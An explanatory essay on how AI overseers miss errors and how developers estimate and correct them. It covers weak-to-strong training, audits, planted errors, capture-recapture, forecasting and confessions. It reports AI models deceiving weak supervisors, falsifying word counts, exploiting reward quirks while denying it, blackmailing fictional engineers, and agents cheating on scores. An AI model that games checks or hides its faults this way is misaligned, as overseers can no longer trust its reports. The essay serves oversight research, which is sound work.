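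Later methods have recovered much more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a four-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 0.97 within five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78, estimated how reliable the supervisor was on different kinds of example and used the student's own predictions where the supervisor seemed unreliable.

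However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each time they received a score based on the correct labels. A developer with a real blind spot has no such score. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method worked only on mathematics, because the student's own predictions about code were much weaker. When the researchers tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew.

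### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues also varied the type of error while keeping the error rate the same. They took numerical features of science questions from a language model, gave the supervisor only some of these features, and gave the student all of them. The student could therefore reproduce any of the supervisor's mistakes, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then took correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels were.

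They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of a limited supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had learned to ignore the random errors but not the systematic ones.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could fit the labels perfectly by copying the verdict. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with an added reward for confidence. Real conversations can contain similar clues, since users often reveal which answer they hope to hear. If raters reward agreement, a model can use those clues to work out what they will approve with very little skill.

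The length of training also matters. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes, sometimes well before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers needed correct labels to identify the peak.

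Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to human overseers. A large model has probably learned little about the quirks of a particular small model, but it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human mistakes much easier to imitate. They add that their tests may have been too easy, because the students had seen examples of human-level performance in their pre-training text, and nobody can provide such examples for work beyond human ability.

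### Inherited and filtered error

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why the type of error can matter more than the amount. Let f give the correct label for every input and g = f + e give the supervisor's label, where e is the supervisor's error. In the simplest case, the student learns the closest approximation to g that it can represent. Let P pick out the part of any pattern that the student can represent, and Q the part that it can't. The supervisor's error then consists of Pe, which the student inherits, and Qe, which it filters out.

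The student may also be unable to represent part of the truth, Qf. What it learns is Pf + Pe, which differs from f by Pe − Qf. These two parts are perpendicular, so their squares add, and the average squared errors are

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖².

The student therefore outperforms the supervisor when it filters out more error than truth. Li and Cai compare two cases with the same average supervisor error.

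| | Mostly filtered | Mostly inherited |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | 1 | 4 |
| Filtered error | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisors' total error | 5 | 5 |
| Truth the student can't represent | 2 | 2 |
| Student's total error | 3 | 6 |

Training improves on the supervisors in the first case and makes things worse in the second. A developer who knew only that the supervisors' average error was 5 couldn't predict which would happen.

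A large language model can represent almost any pattern, so it might seem bound to inherit everything. But Li and Cai's framework also covers students that learn some patterns more readily than others. In ridge regression, a method that penalizes large parameters, the student absorbs a fraction

μ / (μ + λ)

of each pattern, where μ measures how prominent the pattern is in the student's representation of the inputs and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the student absorbs 90% of a pattern with μ = 9, but only 10% of one with μ = 1/9. Stopping training early has a similar effect. This may be why Burns and colleagues' larger students copied fewer mistakes despite having more capacity to do so. They had probably learned strong representations of the right answers and only faint ones of the supervisor's quirks. As with the leakage term in Moya and colleagues' growth equation, the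 outcome depends on the model as well as the overseer.

The theory also implies that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing an overseer. A supervisor whose error is only 3, but entirely inherited, would produce a student with an error of 5, while the less accurate supervisors in the first column of the table would each produce a student with an error of 3. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly across patterns and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some patterns.

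More labels from the same biased supervisor won't necessarily help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a related model of the problem, that training on such labels doesn't converge on the truth. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarizes other theoretical work, which similarly concludes that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the data's structure lets them correct those mistakes.

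### When every supervisor makes the same mistake

Several supervisors can expose some of each other's errors by disagreeing, but not an error they all share. Suppose three raters score an answer 6, 7 and 8 out of 10. If its true quality is 7, their errors are −1, 0 and 1. If its true quality is 3, their errors are 3, 4 and 5. The raters disagree by the same amounts in both cases.

Li and Cai prove this in general. Subtracting one supervisor's label from another's cancels any error they share, so their disagreements show only how each supervisor differs from the group's average. Averaging the labels keeps all of the shared error, because the weights add up to one. The student then learns as much of that error as it can represent.

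Labels alone don't always determine whether a student will be more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds where the truth differs but each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error of 4.25 in one world, where the supervisor's error is 3.25, and 8.25 in the other, where the supervisor's error is 11.25. The best weights for combining the two supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8.

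The overseer's records therefore can't show whether generalization will correct its mistakes, just as they can't show which approvals are mistakes. Training more students doesn't help, but a sample of verified labels can show whether the mistakes will be corrected. The number of verified labels needed to choose good weights depends mainly on the number of supervisors, not on the student's complexity.

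Li and Cai's experiments all use synthetic data, and their proofs assume squared error and a student whose predictions are a linear function of its labels. Training a whole language model doesn't meet the linearity assumption, but the point about common errors doesn't depend on it, because subtraction cancels those errors for any student.

Supervisors can also share a mistake with the data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies cases where both carry the same misleading correlation, such as one with how the data was collected. It proposes training the student on the supervisor's labels, then retraining it on the examples where it is most confident. This retraining should help if the student is most confident where it is right, but not if its confidence comes from the misleading correlation.

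### When training has a second goal

A student that generalizes beyond its supervisor may still lose that advantage if training also rewards something else. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with models that judged which of two replies was harmless. A weak supervisor, such as a version of GPT-2, learned from 4,000 correct examples and then labelled another 4,000 for a stronger student.

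One student learned only from these labels, while others also received training that opposed them. In one version, whenever a student leaned towards the harmful reply, the training strengthened that preference. In another, the student also trained on 4,000 examples that favored helpful replies, and helpfulness can conflict with avoiding harm.

The researchers then found the test cases that the first student judged correctly but a student with conflicting goals got wrong. They defined a deception score as the share of those cases in which the strong model knew the answer but the weak one didn't. A model counted as knowing an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gave that answer a probability of at least 75%.

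When the models were trained as reward models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2. The scores rose as the student became more capable relative to the supervisor. Tests with preference optimization, which included a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, showed the same pattern.

This increase is partly arithmetic, because a stronger student can answer more questions that its supervisor can't. More of its failures would therefore fall on those questions even if the second goal did equal damage everywhere. But Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the number of such questions. They think stronger students may identify which questions their supervisor can't answer and follow the second goal where the supervisor can't detect it.

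A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are weakest where it doesn't know the answer, so they counteract the second goal less there. Yang and colleagues tried to hide the supervisor's limits by keeping only its correct and confident labels, but the scores didn't improve. This fits the simpler explanation, since filtering removed bad labels without adding good ones for the cases the supervisor didn't understand. Even with no second goal, stronger students failed in this way more often than weaker ones, but the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels. Adding a model of intermediate ability between supervisor and student lowered the scores somewhat, as either explanation would predict.

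The first version of the experiment is highly artificial because it deliberately rewarded harmful judgments. The version with helpfulness data is closer to real training, which nearly always has several goals. In both versions, the models chose between existing replies and took no harmful actions of their own. But the deception score included only cases that a student trained on the supervisor's labels alone had judged correctly. A student can generalize well to cases that its supervisor doesn't understand, then lose that benefit later because few reliable labels protect it.

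### From easy tasks to hard ones

Developers could avoid wrong labels by training a model only on tasks the overseer can judge reliably, hoping the model will apply what it learns to harder tasks. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. Burns and colleagues tested it using only correct labels, so that any failure had to come from the missing hard examples.

The chess experiments used puzzles with difficulty ratings based on how well people solve them. Models trained on easy puzzles, such as those rated 1,200 or below, often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did about as well as before training, or slightly worse. Results were better on language tasks, where large models trained on easy examples often did well, although including harder examples generally helped.

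Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ran a more detailed test. They took the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The researchers sorted each set into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others.

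Training helped most on neighboring difficulty levels and less on more distant ones. Sometimes a model did worse on a distant level than it had with no training. Neither easy nor hard examples produced consistent improvement across the whole range.

Other studies disagree. Kordi and colleagues cite two from 2024. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions was often nearly as good as training on hard ones, even for answering hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that reward models generalized from easy to hard tasks more reliably than models fine-tuned to produce answers, which could help oversight by letting a reward model judge work that no rater could. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on hard problems did better at every difficulty level than those trained on easier ones. If that holds widely, the most useful training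 examples will often be those that overseers find hardest to judge.

These studies measure how hard questions are to answer, but a blind spot depends on how hard the answers are to check, which can be very different. Kordi and colleagues found that questions that are hard for models are often not the ones people would expect to be hard. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, human-based measures of difficulty such as school grade level had little or no correlation with difficulty for models, and sometimes a negative one. A task that a rater can't judge may therefore be ordinary for the model, in which case generalization is more likely than these results suggest. But a task that seems only slightly harder to a person may also be much harder for the model.

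### Which blind spots generalization can reach

Corrections are most likely to generalize to errors that no overseer has judged, because nothing in the training data reinforces those errors. The model still has to treat the new situation as similar to the ones where it was corrected. For example, Claude Opus 4's chat training didn't stop it from blackmailing fictional engineers when it acted as an agent. More varied training situations should help, if findings about task performance also apply here, because a new situation is then more likely to resemble one of them.

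An overseer may also catch an error in some situations and approve it in others. The mathematics checker that tolerates off-by-one errors in large answers still rewards exact arithmetic on small numbers. Exact arithmetic also works on large numbers, so training does little to favor a different method for them. Egashira and colleagues' checker approved near-misses on every problem, so their training gave exact answers no advantage over near-misses.

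Invented citations are a harder case. If raters catch them in short answers but approve them in long ones, a model could learn that inventing citations is always bad or that it is bad only in short answers. Length is an easy feature to learn: when Burns and colleagues gave the wrong label to the longest prompts, student models learned those errors much faster than a real supervisor's errors. A developer who suspects that raters are unreliable on long answers might therefore do better to discard those ratings than to train on them. The model would then receive no reward for the invented citations, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it would also have less protection if another part of training favored impressive-looking references.

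Training is most likely to teach an error when the overseer approves it consistently and the model can easily predict that approval. The robot hand met both conditions, and the robot had no earlier knowledge of grasping. A language model usually has relevant knowledge, such as what makes a proof valid. But if raters regularly approve proofs that are persuasive and wrong, the rule "be persuasive" will fit their verdicts better than "be correct", and a model trained on human writing will learn it easily.

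Generalization also can't correct an error that the model can't recognize. Using another AI model as the overseer may not solve this, because capable models increasingly make the same mistakes.

It is hard to find out which of these cases applies. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If nobody can reliably judge those experiments, researchers can't measure whether it learned to do so. They suggest studying generalization on tasks that only experts can judge, with non-experts as overseers and experts providing the correct answers. Another option is to use finished research projects whose results appeared too late to be in the model's training data.

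## Finding and counting the errors an overseer misses

Developers can't tell from an overseer's ordinary records how many of its approvals are mistakes, so they need other information. They can run better checks, plant errors of their own, compare independent reviewers or ask the model what it did, but each method leaves some errors uncounted.

### Auditing approved outputs

The most direct method is to have a more reliable judge, the auditor, check a random sample of approved outputs. The second raters did roughly this when they reviewed ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had called flawless and downgraded 6% of them.

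In the example, the overseer flagged 95 of 1,000 outputs and approved the other 905. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the approved outputs and finds 35 errors, or 11.7%. At that rate, the 905 approved outputs contain about 106 errors. The overseer therefore caught 95 of about 201 errors, or 47%, close to the true catch rate of 47.5%.

An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper limit on the likely error rate. If a share e of approved outputs is wrong, the chance that 300 random ones are all correct is (1 − e)^300, which is below 5% whenever e is more than about 1%. A developer who audits 300 outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For n outputs, the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 outputs would take an audit of about 300,000 outputs that finds none.

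These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every error in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, a clean audit of 300 outputs puts an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. A clean audit puts no limit on errors the auditor never recognizes. In the example, an auditor with the same weaknesses as the overseer would catch 90% of A errors and 5% of B errors. A sample of 300 approved outputs would contain about three A errors and 31 B errors, and this auditor would find four or five in total. The estimated error rate would be 1.5% instead of 11.6%, and a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. An auditor, like a critic, needs evidence or abilities that the overseer lacked to be useful.

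Developers can audit some outputs more heavily than others and still estimate the total number of errors, provided they know each output's chance of selection. If auditors check half of the long answers and a twentieth of the short ones, each error they find in a long answer counts as two and each error in a short answer counts as 20. The estimate is right on average, but finding one more error among the short answers raises it by 20. It doesn't cover approved outputs that had no chance of selection.

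### Planting errors

When errors are rare, auditors spend most of their time on correct outputs. A developer can avoid this by planting errors in known places and counting how many the overseer catches. If the overseer catches a share c of the planted errors and flags n natural ones, the estimated total number of natural errors is n / c.

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as the natural ones. Suppose the developer in the example plants only A errors, and the overseer catches 90% of them. From the overseer's 95 flags on natural errors, the developer would estimate a total of 95 / 0.9, or about 106, and conclude that the overseer missed 11 when it actually missed 105.

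*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how planted errors work in a commercial product. MagicSchool AI sells AI tools to schools and monitors them with automated evaluators. Each evaluator is a language model instructed to look for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or stating false facts. The evaluators raised so many false alarms that analysts couldn't concentrate on real problems. When a second model reviewed 140,000 flagged failures from six months, it failed to corroborate 94% of them.

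The team revised 21 evaluators, rewriting many of the instructions to require a clearer violation and choosing a judge model for each. Most evaluators now run their judge three to five times and raise an alarm only if the output fails every run. On 2,482 test cases, false alarms fell from 3,978 to 45.

These changes could also have made the evaluators miss more real failures. To check, the team assembled 570 artificial examples of severe failures, 12 to 79 per evaluator. People reviewed every example and dropped the borderline ones. The revised evaluators caught all 570, whereas some of the old ones had caught as few as 73.3% of theirs.

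A perfect score on a small set of examples leaves a lot of uncertainty. Rohlfs and colleagues calculate that an evaluator that caught 12 out of 12 could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, while for 79 out of 79 the lower limit is 95.4%. Even these limits may be too high, because the team used the same examples to choose between versions of the evaluators. For the most safety-critical evaluators, they rejected any version that missed a case, so the perfect scores partly reflect that selection.

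The examples also don't show how well the evaluators catch subtle failures, which the new rule is most likely to affect. Suppose a single run catches a blatant failure 99% of the time and a subtle one 70% of the time. If five runs made mistakes independently, all five would catch the blatant failure 95% of the time (0.99^5) and the subtle one only 17% of the time (0.7^5). Runs of the same model tend to agree, so the real drop is probably smaller, but a test of blatant failures would hardly detect it. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure the catch rate for real failures or for moderate and borderline ones. When the runs disagree, the system records the case at a lower priority instead of discarding it, so analysts could audit those cases later.

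MagicSchool's examples, like the bugs planted for CriticGPT, cover only flaws that their writers thought of. Some of the models that wrote candidate failures also serve as judges. A model asked to write a bad answer will probably use flaws it knows about, so a test like this may leave out flaws the judge can't recognize.

Developers can reuse a set of planted errors whenever the overseer changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor upgraded a judge model, and the share of outputs that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. That change was obvious to everybody. If an upgrade had instead made the judge too lenient, it would have flagged fewer outputs, and without planted errors this could have looked like an improvement in the product.

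### Comparing two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch have tags. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many errors two reviewers have both missed.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a set of outputs and another, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The first reviewer found 20 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of two thirds. If 40 errors are two thirds of the total, there are 60 altogether. As a formula,

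total = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) / errors both found = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

Together the reviewers found 50 different errors (40 + 30 − 20), so they missed an estimated ten.

Capture-recapture needs no answer key or planted errors, but it assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier or harder than average for the other to find. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The method estimates 60 errors in total, which implies that the reviewers missed ten. If the outputs contain another 40 errors that neither reviewer can recognize, the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100 and the reviewers have missed 50.

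The estimate can be wrong even if each reviewer catches some errors of every kind. The table shows average results for 100 errors, half of kind A and half of kind B.

| | Same strengths | Opposite strengths |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches | 80% of A, 10% of B | 80% of A, 10% of B |
| Second reviewer catches | 80% of A, 10% of B | 10% of A, 80% of B |
| Errors each reviewer finds | 45 | 45 |
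| Errors both find | 32.5 | 8 |
| Estimated total | 62 | 253 |
| Actual total | 100 | 100 |

When two reviewers have the same strengths, they find many of the same errors, so an estimate of the total based on their overlap tends to be too low. It tends to be too high when their strengths are opposite, because they find few of the same errors. Capable language models increasingly make the same mistakes, so an estimate based on two AI reviewers is more likely to be too low. Developers could add a third reviewer to check whether two of them overlap more than expected, but this wouldn't reveal a blind spot that all three share.

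False alarms inflate the estimate. If ten of the first reviewer's 40 errors aren't real, and the second reviewer didn't report them, the correct estimate is 30 × 30 / 20, or 45. So somebody has to confirm each finding before counting it. The reviewers also mustn't see each other's findings before they finish their own reviews, since that would increase the overlap.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

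Audits, planted errors and capture-recapture all work on outputs already collected. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of a failure that never occurred in testing but might occur after release, when users send far more queries.

A model can respond differently to the same query each time, so a query that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They sometimes measure it by sampling many responses. More often they calculate the model's probability of producing one specific harmful response, which takes much less computing power.

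They then look at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −log(−log p).

The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line,

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b,

then extends the line to rarer queries. A straight line on this scale means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast repeats that factor.

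| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A harmful answer can be likely overall even when no single query is especially risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

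The researchers tested the method on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

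A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the forecast, a developer who saw no failures in 1,000 tests would know only that the average failure rate was probably below 0.3%. The method also worked fairly well when Jones and colleagues used it to forecast how likely a model with various standing instructions was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same population. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by testing on past usage, but users may start asking new kinds of questions, and attackers change their approach when a query fails. Developers also have to define failure in advance, in a form that a program can check. The method can therefore estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur, but it can't discover a kind that nobody has described.

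### Asking the model to confess

A model sometimes has information about its mistakes that its overseer lacks, such as whether it wrote code to pass the tests without solving the problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get this information by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession.

After the model answers, a system message prompts it to list the instructions it was supposed to follow, assess whether it followed each one and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can keep that reward and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

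In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training might favor honesty even if the judge of the confession is easy to fool. Suppose a false denial fools the judge half the time. An honest confession then gets more reward on average if the judge can verify it more than half the time. Verifying a confession is often easy because, as with critiques, confirming a specific flaw takes less work than finding it.

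To test this idea, OpenAI trained a model on tasks like the letter, using a judge that was bad at counting words. As the model learned to fool the judge, the judge became less accurate at assessing the answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. The judge was just as weak in both roles, so this is good evidence that admitting a fault can be easier than hiding it. It's less clear that the same would happen with a subtle flaw in a proof. A judge that couldn't follow the proof might not be able to verify the confession either, and a denial could then get as much reward as an admission.

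OpenAI tested confessions on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations (4.4 / 20).

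Almost all the missed violations occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. This suggests that deliberate deception was rare, but it also means confessions miss errors that neither the model nor the overseer recognizes. Such errors may be common, since the models in Tsui's experiments recognized few of their own natural mistakes.

The format of a confession also limits what it reveals. On a test where the model had a reason to perform badly on purpose, training appeared to make confessions worse. When Barak and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model had admitted to giving wrong answers in most of the apparent failures, but hadn't said it did so to avoid a high score. They also warn that a model may answer developers' questions honestly without mentioning problems the developers didn't think to ask about. A record of the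 model's reasoning could reveal some of those problems.

The judge doesn't need correct answers for the original tasks, so developers could add confessions to all their reinforcement learning. But unless they audited cases where the model reported no problem, they wouldn't know how many errors the confessions missed.

### A reviewer that shares the model's memory

A model trained to hide its misbehavior may also lie when a developer asks about it. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this by training a second personality to review the model's answers. This personality is a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional parameters that developers can switch on or off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so it can't affect that answer. A program then switches it on and inserts an instruction to review the answer honestly. The reviewer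 can draw on the model's internal processing of the conversation as well as the text.

To train the reviewer, Dietz and colleagues gave models the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one encouraging a particular kind of misbehavior, such as flattering the author of an essay. A stronger model saw both answers and both sets of instructions, so it could write a more informed review than somebody who saw only one answer. The researchers kept examples only if the model had misbehaved, seemed to be aware of it and hadn't made it obvious in the answer.

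The method was tested on a Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit imaginary preferences in its reward system and to deny doing so. For instance, the model would mention countries' populations for no good reason. Half of the test answers exploited one of these preferences.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model without the second personality | 0% | 100% |
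| An ordinary Llama model | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The second personality | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model could judge only from the text, so the gap between 46.1% and 96.6% suggests that the second personality used information the text didn't contain. Its written reviews often named the imaginary preference. When Dietz and colleagues left all topics related to reward exploitation out of its training data, it still flagged 96.3% of the exploiting answers.

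The results would look different if misbehavior were rare. Among 10,000 answers of which 1% exploited a preference, the second personality would flag about 97 of the 100 bad answers and 465 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. Estimating the number of errors from its flags is also risky. If it flagged 6% of answers, correcting for its known error rates would give

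(0.06 − 0.047) / (0.966 − 0.047) = 1.4%

as the true share of bad answers. But if it wrongly flagged 6% of clean answers in real use, instead of 4.7%, the true share could be zero.

The second personality was generally effective on topics outside its training data, but it was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model can make up a figure without internally representing it as false, whereas flattery and reward exploitation involve knowingly acting against the user's interests. If that is right, this kind of review would also miss an invented citation that the model takes to be real.

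The researchers trained each version of the large model only once and reported results from the best of several review instructions, so the percentages may be slightly too favorable. An automated attacker that targeted the reviewer directly also got it to pass harmful content, after about four attempts on average.

### Training against the errors an audit finds

Developers can use an audit to find errors the overseer accepted, then use those errors as corrective data. The simplest approach is to train the model to make them less often, but because the model's answers share parameters, this could also make correct answers less common. Moya and colleagues designed projected audit correction to avoid that.

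It starts from two directions in which training could adjust the model's parameters. Let g be the direction that raises the checker's approval rate fastest, and h the direction that makes accepted errors more common fastest. Ordinary training follows g. Subtracting some of h would make errors rarer but might also slow the rise in approval. The method first removes the part of h that lies along g,

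v = h − ((g · h) / ‖g‖²) g,

and then updates the model in the direction

g − λv,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because v is perpendicular to g, subtracting it doesn't change how fast the approval rate is rising at that moment. Every approved answer is either correct or an accepted error, so any reduction in the errors' growth adds the same amount to the growth of correct answers.

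Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.5, 1), so v = (0, 1). With λ = 1, the rates of change are as follows.

| Update | Approval | Accepted errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction: g | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Unprojected correction: g − h | +0.5 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Projected correction: g − v | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The errors become rarer only if the correction is strong enough that λ‖v‖² is greater than g · h. If h pointed in exactly the same direction as g, v would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

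Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on the errors' share of approved answers, q, over a period of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is the most that ordinary training pushes the log-odds towards errors, and κ is a lower bound on the correction's effectiveness. With an initial share of 50%, λκ = 2 and D = 0.4, the limit falls over time from 50% towards 5%. Some errors can therefore remain if training keeps pushing towards them, but a stronger correction lowers the limit.

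The proof assumes that audits are always right and cover every accepted error the model produces, that the checker never rejects a correct answer, and that the correction stays effective throughout. In practice, developers must estimate both directions from a limited number of answers. Moya and colleagues audited a random share of approved answers and, as in a weighted audit, gave each error they found more weight when that share was smaller.

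They tried this on the task where Qwen2-0.5B had learned to copy a hint instead of replacing digits. Each training run produced 320 answers. The table gives results on new prompts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Correct answers | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| No audits | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected, all approved answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
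| Projected, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected, all approved answers audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing only a quarter of the approved answers reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72, with little loss of accuracy. The projection mainly made accuracy rise faster. With full audits, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, but the simpler correction's final accuracy was at least as high, so most of the benefit came from the audits.

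Just 72 audits were probably enough because nearly all the errors came from copying the hint, so each one the auditors found helped correct the others. The audits would probably have achieved much less if the errors had as little in common as the 55 different wrong programs in Zhang's experiment. Every approved answer also had the same chance of an audit. In a simpler simulation where the audits always covered the same answers, errors remained common when those answers included only a small share of the errors.

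An auditor's blind spot could even make this correction harmful. The method produces fewer of the errors that auditors recognize but preserves the growth in approval, so other approved answers must replace those errors. The replacements could be correct answers or errors that the auditor also approves. Moya and colleagues rule out such errors in their guarantee only by assuming that the audits find every error.

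### Automating the repair of known failures

Correcting a failure is much easier once developers can measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August by Anthropic and academic researchers, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five agents each worked on one of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and unsupported claims. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes and saw the score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

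Each failure had three to five public tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed, and then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. This requirement seems to have mattered, because methods developed against a single test didn't generalize.

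The agents reduced all ten failures. For each, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the benefits carried over to larger models. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents because, unlike the people, they could test and revise their ideas, and because their result was the best of about 150 attempts.

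A monitoring system confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and others imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor that reviewed suspicious attempts was built on the same model as the agents, so it may share some of their blind spots, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating it recognized.

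In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples. But the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it didn't test whether the two models were similarly safe in other ways.

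Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot target a failure that is unknown or too rare to measure. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. They also suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test. This would shorten the time between discovering a failure and correcting it, though somebody would still have to recognize the first examples.
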